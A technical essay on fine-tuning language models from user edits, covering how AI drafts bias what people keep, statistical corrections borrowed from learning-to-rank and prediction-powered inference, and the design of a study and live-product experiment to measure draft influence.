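*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* points out that one edit contains three kinds of feedback. The developer can train the model to imitate the final text as a demonstration. The developer can also pair the final text with the draft and train the model to favour the final text, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. Finally, the developer can treat the edit distance as a penalty and train the model to minimise it. CIPHER,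 the algorithm by Gao and colleagues, instead describes the user's preference in words.

After a light edit, CIPHER stores its own guess at the user's preference, because a language model prompted to explain a tiny edit will output that the user has no preference. CIPHER reuses what it stores, so a wrong guess can affect later drafts, and the user may again leave it uncorrected.

Suppose a system makes each draft as long as the last version the user sent. Omar wants 120 words and has a λ of 0.5, so each of his edits halves the gap between the draft's length and 120. He cuts the first draft from 200 words to 160, the next to 140, and the one after that to 130. But if the system ignores edits of up to ten words, its drafts never get shorter than 140 words, because it treats his cut from 140 to 130 as approval of the draft.

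*Principled Fine-tuning* proves a more general version of this result. If every user has at least a γ chance of turning any draft into the best possible response, one round of editing reduces the distance between the texts and the optimum to at most 1 − γ times what it was. Here 1 − γ plays much the same role as λ. A model that imitates the final texts can keep an error of about that size however many edits it learns from, while the paper's error bound for DPO has no such term.

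The paper's experiments used language models as users. "Strong" users edited a draft to satisfy every preference on a list, while "weak" users satisfied only some of the preferences, picked at random. The table gives the edit distance relative to the length of the draft when strong users edited the trained models' output on the summarisation task.

| Training method | Trained on strong users' edits | Trained on weak users' edits |
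|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitating the weak users' texts produced almost no improvement, as the theory predicts. DPO worked better with weak users but made the model worse when it learned from strong ones. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output. Combining the two objectives worked best for summaries, while DPO alone worked best for emails. The weak users are a reasonable stand-in for people who stop editing early. Like the simulated user of Gao and colleagues, however, they don't represent people whom a draft persuades.

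### A pleasantry in a thousand drafts

Suppose 1,000 people each receive a draft ending with a pleasantry such as "I hope this helps", and 300 of them delete it. In a randomly assigned group that writes without a draft, 60% end without one. About 600 of the 1,000 therefore did not want the pleasantry, and half of those 600 kept it anyway.

If the developer uses the final texts as demonstrations, 700 of the 1,000 examples will contain the pleasantry. Although only 40% of people wanted it, the model will learn to write it in 70% of messages, because imitation training doesn't distinguish text people endorsed from text they only kept.

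Training on pairs has the opposite problem. DPO compares how much training raises the probability of the final text with how much it raises that of the draft. A sentence that appears in both adds about the same amount to each side, so it largely cancels. It may not cancel completely, because its probability depends on the words before it, which the person may have changed. The 700 pairs in which people kept the pleasantry therefore have almost no effect on how often the model uses it, while the other 300 all count against it, so the model may drop the pleasantry altogether.

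*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a similar problem in search engines. If someone skips the top result and clicks the third, an engine can infer that they preferred the third. But preferences inferred this way can only favor a lower result over a higher one, so a model trained on them tends to reverse the order shown.

If some drafts left out the pleasantry, people who add it would provide pairs in its favour. The case for DPO in *Principled Fine-tuning* depends on having edits in both directions. It assumes that the chance of editing text A into text B, divided by the chance of editing B into A, equals the ratio of B's probability to A's under the optimal model. Suppose 60% of people don't want the pleasantry and 40% do, and half of each group edit a draft that goes against their preference. Then 30% of people delete the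 pleasantry when the draft includes it, and 20% add it when it is missing. The ratio is 3 to 2, the same as 60% to 40%. Draft influence doesn't distort the ratio here because it is equally strong in both directions.

If adding a sentence takes more thought than deleting one, perhaps only a quarter of those who want the pleasantry will add it. The ratio then becomes 30 to 10, and judging by the pairs, 75% of people would rather leave it out. The calculation is the same as for consistent users' preferences, and it also fails when the people who act on their preferences differ from those who don't.

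Edit cost is misleading when some drafts influence the user more than others. Suppose Omar wants 120 words. A plain 140-word draft has little influence on him (λ = 0.2), so he cuts 16 words, leaving 124. A polished 200-word draft has more influence (λ = 0.9), so he cuts only 8 words, leaving 192. A system that minimises edits will choose the polished draft, although its length is four times as far from what he wanted.

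### Inverting the model

Neither CIPHER nor the training methods in *Principled Fine-tuning* correct for draft influence. Researchers have developed corrections for biased clicks and imperfect predictions, and a developer could adapt them to edits, but that evidence comes from other kinds of data. The simplest correction uses the working model's formula for the prior preference:

P = (F − λD) / (1 − λ)

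For the pleasantry, D is 1 because every draft has it, and the average F is 0.7. λ is 0.5 because half of the people who would have left it out kept it. The formula gives (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, the share who wanted the pleasantry. This result adds nothing to what the no-draft group already showed, because λ was estimated from that group. The formula becomes useful when the developer applies λ from a small experiment to a much larger log.

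The main weakness of the inversion is that it magnifies errors. Any error in F is divided by 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.8 it becomes five times as large. If someone pastes a ten-word address into their message for reasons unrelated to their usual preference, the estimate of P rises by 50 words. Averaging over many messages helps, but at λ = 0.8 it takes 25 times as many messages to reduce the effect of such accidents to its level at λ = 0. Ordinary variation in what people want is less of a problem, because the draft has already shrunk it by a factor of 1 − λ and the formula restores it to its original size.

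An error in λ can matter as much. If Omar's λ were 0.8, he would send 184 words after seeing a 200-word draft. The formula then returns 120 words with the correct λ, 136 with a λ of 0.75, and 93 with a λ of 0.85.

The result is also a number rather than a text, so a developer who estimates that Omar wanted 120 words still has no 120-word message for the model to imitate. But a system like CIPHER could store "prefers about 120 words" as its description of his preference, and a system that learns from pairs could generate two candidates and favour the one closer to that length.

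P may not make sense for a single yes-or-no choice. With D = 1 and λ = 0.5, a person who keeps the pleasantry gets a P of 1, and a person who deletes it gets −1, although nobody can want a pleasantry −1 times. The average over all 1,000 people is still correct, at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

### Weighting the deletions

Another approach, inverse propensity weighting, keeps the texts and changes how much each one counts. Joachims and colleagues assume that people click on a search result only if they look at it and find it relevant. People are less likely to look at results further down the page, so the researchers divide each click by the probability that the person looked at that result. If one person in ten looks at the tenth result, a click on it counts ten times.

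In the same way, a person deletes a pleasantry only if they don't want it and also bother to remove it. About 600 people didn't want it and 300 of them deleted it, so the chance of deleting an unwanted pleasantry was 0.5, and the developer gives each deletion a weight of 2. Of the 700 people who kept it, 400 wanted it, so the developer can count each kept pleasantry as 4/7 of an endorsement. The weighted data then contain 600 votes against the pleasantry and 400 in favour.

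The calculation assumes that the no-draft group's choices show what the other group wanted, although people starting from a blank page are more likely to leave things out. It also assumes that nobody who wanted the pleasantry deleted it, and that everyone who didn't want it had the same chance of deleting it, unless the developer has recorded information that explains the differences. Weighting can't account for people who didn't want it but had no chance of deleting it.

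Suppose 300 people hate the pleasantry and 80% of them delete it, while another 300 mildly dislike it and 20% delete it. This again gives 300 deletions, or 600 votes when weighted by 2. But 480 of these votes come from the first group and 120 from the second, when each should have 300. If the first group mostly writes short business emails, the model will learn too much about those emails and too little about the others. A developer who could tell the groups apart would weight the first group's deletions by 1.25 and the second's by 5.

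### Finding the weights and limiting them

Joachims and colleagues estimated how often people look at each position with a small experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen rank between 1 and 21. The document stayed the same, so the drop in clicks after it moved showed how much less often people looked at its new position. At the lowest point, they looked about 12% as often as at the top. A ranking trained with weights based on these estimates significantly outperformed the engine's hand-crafted one.

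Researchers could do something similar with drafts by randomly placing the same pleasantry in either short or long drafts. If people delete it from 30% of the short drafts and 15% of the long ones, those who don't want it are half as likely to remove it from a long draft as from a short one. This assumes a draft's length doesn't change whether people want a pleasantry.

The relative chance of removal is enough for search, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the order of the results. But deciding whether to include the pleasantry requires comparing the number of people for and against it, so the developer still needs a no-draft group or some other way to find the actual chance of removal.

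Weighted estimates become unreliable when people rarely delete what they don't want. If only 2% of the 600 people who don't want the pleasantry remove it, about 12 people delete it, and each gets a weight of 50. The resulting estimate of 600 has a standard error of about 170 people from chance alone. At a removal rate of 50%, the standard error is about 24.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. With a cap of 10, the 12 deletions would stand for only 120 people. But Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that capping improved results on small datasets, where uncapped weighting did worse than no correction. They also found it safer to overestimate small probabilities than to underestimate them. If the true removal rate is 2% but the developer estimates 4%, the 12 deletions stand for 300 people. With an estimate of 1%, they stand for 1,200,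 which is more than the number of drafts.

### Why reweighting cannot fix false endorsements

Skipping the deletions and scaling down the features that people keep does not work, for a reason that Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) show in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*. People trust search engines, so they sometimes click on a highly ranked result that is not relevant. Weighting can make up for clicks that are missing because people didn't look at a result. But trust adds clicks that should not be there, and the researchers prove that, outside very special cases, no set of weights chosen without already knowing which results are relevant can remove the effect of these extra clicks.

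Drafts lead some people to keep phrases they don't want. Suppose 40% of people want a pleasantry in the draft and 70% keep it. Nobody wants a second phrase, "as per my previous message", but 50% keep it. Multiplying both retention rates by the same number can't recover the true figures of 40% and zero, but subtracting 50 percentage points from each and then dividing by 0.5 does.

Vardasbi and colleagues use the same two steps for clicks. If the probability of a click is α times the probability that a result is relevant, plus β, they replace each recorded click c (1 for a click, 0 for none) with (c − β)/α. For a feature that is in the draft, α is 1 − λ and β is λ, so this is the same as inverting the working model. The correction becomes ordinary weighting when β is zero and fails when α is zero, because people then click equally often on relevant and irrelevant results. In tests with simulated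 clicks on two large search datasets, this method came closer to the best possible ranking than weighting alone.

The earlier weights for the pleasantry avoid this problem because they differ between people who keep it and people who delete it. But the 4/7 weight depends on how many people wanted the pleasantry, so a developer can't reuse it for other features. If 20% of people wanted some other phrase in the draft and half of the rest deleted it, 60% would keep it, and each kept phrase would count as only a third of an endorsement.

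### Adding a small sample written without drafts

A developer can also correct an average without estimating λ, by combining many edited messages with a few that people wrote unaided. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a general method for this. It applies when a machine-learning model can predict an outcome for many cases but researchers have measured the true outcome for only a few. The estimate is

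average prediction in the large sample − average error in the small sample

where the error is the prediction minus the true value.

The developer can use part of the log to train a model that predicts the length of the edited reply from the incoming message. These predictions include the draft's influence. The developer then withholds the draft for a random sample of new messages and compares the predicted lengths with the lengths of the replies people write without it. The model is needed because nobody has both an edited and an unaided reply to the same message, so the edited replies can't serve directly as the predictions.

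Suppose the predicted length averages 160 words over 10,000 messages. For 200 messages written without a draft, the predictions average 158 words but people write an average of 121, so the predictions are 37 words too long on average. Subtracting 37 from 160 gives an estimated average prior preference of 123 words.

The gain in precision depends on how much the prediction errors vary. If unaided lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, the 200 messages alone give a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 words. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 40 words and their errors have a standard deviation of 30, combining the 200 messages with the edited ones narrows the interval to about ±4. Predictions that are all too high by the same amount, even a large one, don't widen the interval. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 60, the interval grows to more than ±8, and the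 developer would do better to ignore the edited messages.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, so that poor ones have little effect. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers cases where no good prediction model exists and researchers must train one on the small sample. A developer could use it to predict unaided lengths directly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the basic estimator to surveys, combining a few human answers with many simulated ones.

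The method requires both samples to come from the same population of messages. If people could choose which messages to write without a draft, they might choose the easy ones, and the error measured on those would be wrong for the rest. The prediction model also must not be trained on the messages used to correct it. The draft's influence does not have to be linear or the same for everyone.

The result describes a population, so a developer can't tell from the corrected average of 123 words that Omar wanted 120 and Ruth 160. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians and regression coefficients, so a developer could also estimate how the preferred length depends on the length of the question, or how often people want a pleasantry in a message to a stranger.

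### Learning without estimating the influence

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, take a different approach, in which the system only needs people's edits to be improvements. One of their examples is a person who corrects some of the mistakes in a machine translation. The corrected version is better than the original but may be far from the best translation. If U is how much the person values a text, they assume that

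U(edited) − U(draft) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(draft)]

for some α greater than 0 and at most 1. An edit with α = 0.2 recovers at least a fifth of the possible improvement.

Their basic algorithm scores each text by a weighted sum of its features and offers the one with the highest score. After each edit, it adds the features of the edited text to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. The average shortfall in value between the texts it offers and the best ones, which the researchers call regret, is then at most

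2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

after T rounds. R limits the size of the feature vectors and ‖w‖ is the size of the person's true weights. The algorithm does not need to know α. If some edits fall short of the assumed improvement, the bound gains a term equal to their average shortfall divided by α.

In a study of web searches by 16 students, Shivaswamy and Joachims used the students' clicks to reorder the results. The new order was better than the original for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%. The clicks remained informative even when the researchers reversed the original results. These findings support the assumption more strongly for search, where a click takes little effort, than for long drafts.

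If Omar's dissatisfaction is proportional to how far a message is from 120 words, editing removes a fraction 1 − λ of it, so the assumption holds with α = 1 − λ. At λ = 0.8, the bound on regret is five times as large as at λ = 0, and it takes 25 times as many rounds to reach the same level. The developer doesn't have to estimate λ, but needs more data when λ is high.

The algorithm changes its drafts as it goes, so it can learn things that cannot be learned from a fixed log. Suppose again that 30% of people delete the pleasantry when it is there and 20% add it when it is missing. Each addition raises the pleasantry's weight by one, each deletion lowers it by one, and the algorithm includes the pleasantry whenever the weight is above zero. The weight starts at zero, so the algorithm leaves the pleasantry out for 5 drafts on average before someone adds it, then includes it for about 3.3 before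 someone deletes it. It therefore includes the pleasantry 40% of the time, which is the share of people who want it. It cannot identify those people unless its features also describe the user and the task.

Like the pair-based method, the result depends on people adding and deleting equally readily. The guarantee also assumes that U stays fixed. If a draft persuades people to want a longer message, their edits may improve the text by their new standard but not by their old one. If someone never deletes pleasantries they dislike, α is zero for that feature, so more rounds will not help.

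### One λ for different people

The corrections that use λ work best when everyone has the same λ. The earlier mix of people like Ruth and people like Omar averages 140 words unaided, 160 after a 200-word draft and 135 after a 100-word draft. The table shows what the inversion returns for each draft.

| λ used in the correction | 200-word draft | 100-word draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, the average from randomised drafts | 146.7 | 146.7 |
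| 0.33, from a no-draft control and the 200-word draft | 140 | 152.5 |
| Each person's own λ | 140 | 140 |

Correcting with the true average λ gives the wrong answer because the people who are easier to influence also want shorter messages. The ratio from the no-draft control gives the right average for the 200-word draft, because it came from comparing that draft with no draft, but it fails for the 100-word draft. A developer who needs only an average should estimate the correction on the same mix of drafts that produced the log.

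Precise individual estimates would solve this problem. But partial pooling gave Ruth a λ of 0.21 in an earlier example, and with that value her 160-word message implies a preference of 149 words instead of 160.

Each feature also needs its own estimate of λ. For the agency, structure and coherence of scientific abstracts, the earlier estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, so the correction would magnify errors 2.5 to 5 times. If people have no preference about a feature, it would be better to leave it out of the preference data than to correct it, because the correction would mostly amplify noise.

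### When the drafting model changes

An estimate of λ also depends on the drafts that produced it. People may rely more on a new model because it writes better, or less because they have learned to spot its style. If the developer keeps using the old value, the error in the estimated prior preference is

(true λ − λ used) × (D − P) / (1 − λ used)

Suppose the developer measured Omar's λ as 0.5, but it is 0.7 with the new model. Omar wants to send 120 words. If the new model's draft is 200 words long, he sends 176, and the old λ gives an estimate of 152 for the length he wanted. If the draft is only 140 words long, he sends 134, and the estimate is 128.

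The error from an outdated λ shrinks as drafts get closer to what people want, but a new λ also becomes harder to estimate because people have less distance to move. An outdated λ remains harmful for features the model still gets wrong, such as a pleasantry it adds to every message.

Training on corrected data also changes the drafts, so one experiment before training isn't enough. A developer could keep withholding the draft for a random 2% of messages, which would supply the 200 unaided messages per 10,000 used in the earlier example. The developer could then update the correction to the average with each new model. Estimating λ for individual users would still require repeated observations of the same people.

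## One study that combines the designs and tests the correction

A developer who plans to correct edited data needs to know how strongly the drafts influence people, and whether the corrected data predict people's preferences better than the raw data do. One study can answer both questions. In the example here, people reply to work emails, and the results are invented.

### The plan

In the first session, each person answers four emails: two without a draft, one with a 100-word draft and one with a 200-word draft. The researchers prepare several drafts of each length in advance, using only the incoming email. They randomly assign each person to one of four orders.

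| Group | First email | Second email | Third email | Fourth email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No draft | Short draft | Long draft | No draft |
| 2 | Short draft | No draft | No draft | Long draft |
| 3 | No draft | Long draft | Short draft | No draft |
| 4 | Long draft | No draft | No draft | Short draft |

Each draft length appears once in every position, so practice and fatigue affect both lengths equally. The emails also rotate, so no email appears mostly with one kind of draft.

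A random quarter of the participants write their own reply before they see each draft, then edit the draft like everyone else. A week later, all participants answer a fifth email without help and choose between two unlabelled replies to a sixth.

The researchers can't use length to test whether the drafts' influence lasts a week, because by then everyone has seen both a short draft and a long one. So they vary a second feature between people. For a random half, both drafts end with "Please let me know if you have any questions", and for the other half neither does.

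| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Reply with the long draft minus reply with the short draft, same person | Average λ for length |
| The same difference, using only people's first replies | Average λ without carry-over |
| First replies written without a draft | Average prior preference |
| A person's two replies without a draft | Baseline variation |
| No-draft replies just after a long draft minus those just after a short one | Immediate carry-over |
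| λ among people who write first minus λ among the rest | Effect of writing first |
| Use of the closing line a week later, by the drafts people had | Lasting influence |
| Choice between two unlabelled replies | Preference when neither option requires typing |

### When the estimates disagree

The working model has two unknown averages, P and λ, but the study measures three average reply lengths: with no draft, with a short draft and with a long one. The third average therefore provides a check on the model.

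Suppose people average 120 words without a draft, 130 with the short, 100-word draft and 150 with the long, 200-word one. The drafts differ by 100 words and the replies by 20, so λ is 0.2. Solving the model for P gives (130 − 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 137.5 words, but people wrote only 120 without a draft. A researcher who had only the short draft and the no-draft control would calculate λ = (130 − 120)/(100 − 120) = −0.5 and might conclude that people had moved away from the draft's length.

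One explanation for the gap is that starting from a blank page takes effort, so people stop early and any draft lengthens their replies. Another is that the people who are easiest to influence also want shorter emails, as in the mix of Ruths and Omars. To distinguish these, the researchers can split participants by the average length of their two no-draft replies and calculate λ in each half. If λ is much higher in the half who write less, the second explanation accounts for at least part of the gap. If λ is the same in both halves, the first explanation is more likely.

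A gap between the first two rows of the table would suggest carry-over. If the estimate of λ is 0.35 from first replies but 0.2 from all replies, people who had just edited a long draft may have kept writing long replies when they got the short draft. The first-reply estimate is then safer, although it uses less data.

A lower λ among people who write first would mean either that writing makes them attached to their own version or that they have had longer to think. The changes people usually make on a second pass cancel out, because the people who write first revise with both the long and the short draft.

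### How many people the study needs

Sample size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. They usually express it as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. To compare two separate groups, they need

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For d = 0.22, the answer is about 325 people per group, or 650 in all. An effect of 0.22 is realistic, since it is about the size of the shift in attitudes in the first experiment with opposed writing assistants. If email lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, it amounts to 11 words, which corresponds to a λ of 0.11 when the drafts are 100 words apart.

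When each person writes under both conditions, the total is

N = 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where r is the correlation between two texts by the same person. With r = 0.6, the study needs about 130 people. It needs 195 if r is 0.4 and 65 if r is 0.8, so a small pilot to measure r is worth the trouble.

The comparison between people with and without the closing line in their drafts determines how many people the study needs, because it involves separate groups. With 325 people in each group, the researchers can detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share who write the line a week later, if roughly 30% do so overall. They would need to recruit more than 800 people if they expect a fifth not to return.

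With 650 people, the average λ for length has a standard error of about 0.02, or about 0.06 if the researchers use only first replies. They can detect an effect of writing first if it changes λ by at least about 0.12.

### Why differences between people take far more data

The same study provides little information about how λ varies from person to person. When r is 0.6, the chance difference in length between two replies by the same person has a standard deviation of about 45 words. Dividing this by the 100-word difference between the drafts gives each person's estimated λ a standard error (s) of about 0.45. If the true λs have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.2, only a sixth of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between people.

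Subtracting the variation between people's two no-draft replies will not isolate that sixth, because drafts shrink ordinary variation as well. The researchers need each person to do the pair of draft tasks twice. Someone who is easily influenced will tend to have a high estimate both times, while chance differences will not repeat, so the covariance between the two estimates equals τ². To detect it with 80% power, the study needs

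N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(τ² + s²)² + τ⁴] / τ⁴

Showing that people differ in λ would take about 290 people, or 1,160 edited replies, when τ is 0.2, compared with 260 replies for the average λ. When τ is 0.1, it would take nearly 3,500 people. Even then, the researchers would not know any one person's λ. To estimate Omar's with a standard error of 0.1, they would need about 20 pairs of edited replies from him alone.

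### Testing the correction on text written without a draft

In the week between the sessions, the researchers train one model on the edited replies as they stand and another on corrected data. Each model then answers the fifth email, and the researchers compare its replies with what participants wrote unaided. A third model, trained on the no-draft replies from the first session, serves as a benchmark. If the model trained on corrected data can't match it, the developer may do better to collect more unaided text.

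The training data should include only replies to the long draft. The two draft lengths average 150 words, so if people want about 140, including replies to both would cancel most of the drafts' influence and leave little to correct. Drafts in a real product would also be more likely to err in one direction.

The researchers should also estimate λ from half the participants and test the correction on the other half. Otherwise, the same chance variation could affect both the correction and the test.

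Suppose people average 160 words with the long draft and 140 a week later without one. A model trained on the raw data will write replies that are 20 words too long on average. A model that predicted each person's usual length would still typically miss a single email by about 32 words, because each person's emails vary in length. Adding a constant error of 20 words raises this typical (root mean square) error only to 37, so a perfect correction would reduce it by only about 5 words. The average error shows the improvement more clearly, since its standard error with 325 people is only about 3 words.

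The unlabelled replies to the sixth email come from the first two models, in random order. If people choose the corrected model's reply well over half the time, the correction has passed a second test that does not depend on how much they are willing to type.

The two tests could disagree if people write short replies but choose the longer reply from the uncorrected model. They might do this because they dislike typing or because the study's drafts led them to prefer longer emails. To tell these apart, the researchers can offer the same choice to a few hundred people who never saw the drafts. If those people choose the longer reply just as often, the drafts probably did not create the preference.

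### Why fewer edits can be a bad sign

Many developers would use a simpler test and measure how much people edit the new model's drafts. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) offers a framework for estimating how much editing a drafted reply to a patient would need. Editing is a sensible measure of workload, but people also edit less when a draft influences them more, as Omar's plain and polished drafts showed.

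*Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors answering patients' questions, provides realistic numbers. The doctors' edits typically shortened answers from about 356 characters to 264. If λ was 0.25, they wanted about 234 characters. If a more polished draft of the same length raised λ to 0.6, the doctors would send 307 characters. Their edits would shrink from 92 characters to 49, which looks like a great improvement, but the gap between what they sent and what they wanted would grow from 30 characters to 73.

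People's own ratings also match their edits only loosely. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people rated how well AI summaries suited an audience, such as children watching television, and then revised them. Their ratings correlated with edit distance at −0.32, so the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in editing.

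Gröner and Chiou assumed that the first summary always needed edits, so they excluded 16 people who changed nothing in it. Their conclusions held under looser exclusion rules, but a study of draft influence shouldn't exclude people for this reason. Those who send a draft unchanged may be the people it influences most, and leaving them out would make the estimate of λ too low.

Comparing the draft with text the person writes independently removes the draft's influence from the measure. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, built a benchmark called PLUME that uses this kind of comparison. The assistant and a simulated user complete the same task separately, partly because the researchers found that editing a draft "unduly influences" what the user writes.

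The measure of distance still matters, because two people with the same preferences can choose different words. In PLUME, the correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the preferences the assistant had to work from was 0.01, compared with −0.43 in the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, where users edited the assistant's text. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues got better results by having a language model judge how well a text satisfied each preference. The email study should likewise compare features such as length or the closing line, rather than count the words that differ.

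### Simulated users with a known λ

Simulated users are cheap, but their preferences are usually fixed in advance, so they can't reveal a draft that changes what people want.

Adding human editors does not help if researchers also assign the editors' preferences. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit 20 summaries to fit a stated preference. The editors left 60% of the summaries from CIPHER unchanged, and 76.7% of those from a system that knew the preference. CIPHER therefore often satisfied the stated preference, but the experiment could not show whether drafts changed what the editors wanted, because they were following instructions.

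Gröner and Chiou show how far simulated and human editors can differ. With GPT-4o as the editor, two methods of learning preferences needed only a single summary to outperform a system that learned nothing. With human editors, only one of the methods brought a significant improvement, and Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because all eight people in the group seemed simply to cut sentences. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did.

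A language model that edits a draft may leave features its instructions don't mention as they were, so its λ for those features can be well above zero. But nobody has set that λ or knows its value. A more useful simulation starts with a chosen one:

1. Draw a usual length for each simulated person and add variation for the task and for chance, which gives P.
2. Assign drafts exactly as the real study would.
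3. Calculate each final length as (1 − λ)P + λD, with λ set to, say, 0.3.
4. Run the planned analysis without giving it λ, and compare its estimate with 0.3.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The estimates should average 0.3, and about 950 of the 95% confidence intervals should contain that value. For a yes-or-no feature, the simulated person can follow the draft with probability λ and their own preference otherwise. To test the training method as well, the researchers can have a language model write replies with the calculated features, then check whether the corrected model recovers P.

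The simulation is most informative when the researchers break the model's assumptions. Suppose λ is 0.5 for everyone, but people discard any draft more than 80 words from what they want. Half want 100 words and half want 140. The first half send 100 words with either draft, because the short one matches their preference and they discard the long one. The second half send 120 words with the short draft and 170 with the long one. The analysis returns an average λ of 0.25. That is correct for these two drafts, but it is half the true value for a 150-word draft, which nobody would discard. Adding a draft of intermediate length to the real study would reveal the problem.

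This kind of simulation tests whether the analysis can recover λ when people behave as the researchers assumed, but it can't measure how strongly drafts influence real people.

### Withholding some drafts in a live product

After the study, the developer can keep withholding drafts from a random 2% of tasks, as in the earlier example. Someone who answers 50 emails a week would write about one a week without a draft. If a draft saves 30 seconds, they would spend an extra 30 seconds a week on email.

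Clinicians may lose even less when a draft is withheld. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that drafts saved little time overall, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt that drafts lightened their load. Withholding a draft is not clearly worse for patients either. In the study by Chen and colleagues, physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments, and a risk of death in one.

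The developer should exempt people who depend on drafts, for example because typing is painful. Exemptions have to come before the random draw, or people will leave only the easy emails in the no-draft group. If a product lets people request a draft for an email assigned to the no-draft group, the developer should still analyze that email as part of that group.

Users should know that the product sometimes withholds drafts and why, and should be able to refuse. Permission to measure their unaided text does not automatically cover training on it, particularly when the messages contain medical details. The estimates apply only to people who agree, since those who refuse may write differently.

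Varying a draft's length is fairly harmless, but varying its opinions can change people's attitudes as well as their texts, as the experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* did. A general notice about product testing is not adequate consent for that, so experiments that vary opinions should be separate studies that people join knowingly, and the researchers should explain afterwards what they did.

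Regular users' unaided emails also reflect months of earlier drafts. To measure this effect, the developer can delay drafts by three months for a random group of new users. Just before their drafts begin, the developer compares this group's emails with the unaided emails of users who had drafts from the start. The delayed group should be small because it gives up much more help than users who write one email a week unaided.

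When the drafting model changes, the developer should run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks, randomly assigning each email to one of them. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of a busy season or an influx of new users could look like a change in λ.

Better drafts make the estimate of λ less precise. With 200 unaided emails, a λ of 0.25 and drafts that are 60 words too long on average, the standard error of λ is about 0.04. If the new model's drafts are only 20 words too long, the standard error rises to about 0.13, and the developer needs 1,800 unaided emails to bring it back to 0.04. The average prior preference is no harder to estimate, so a developer who needs only that average can keep withholding 2% of drafts.
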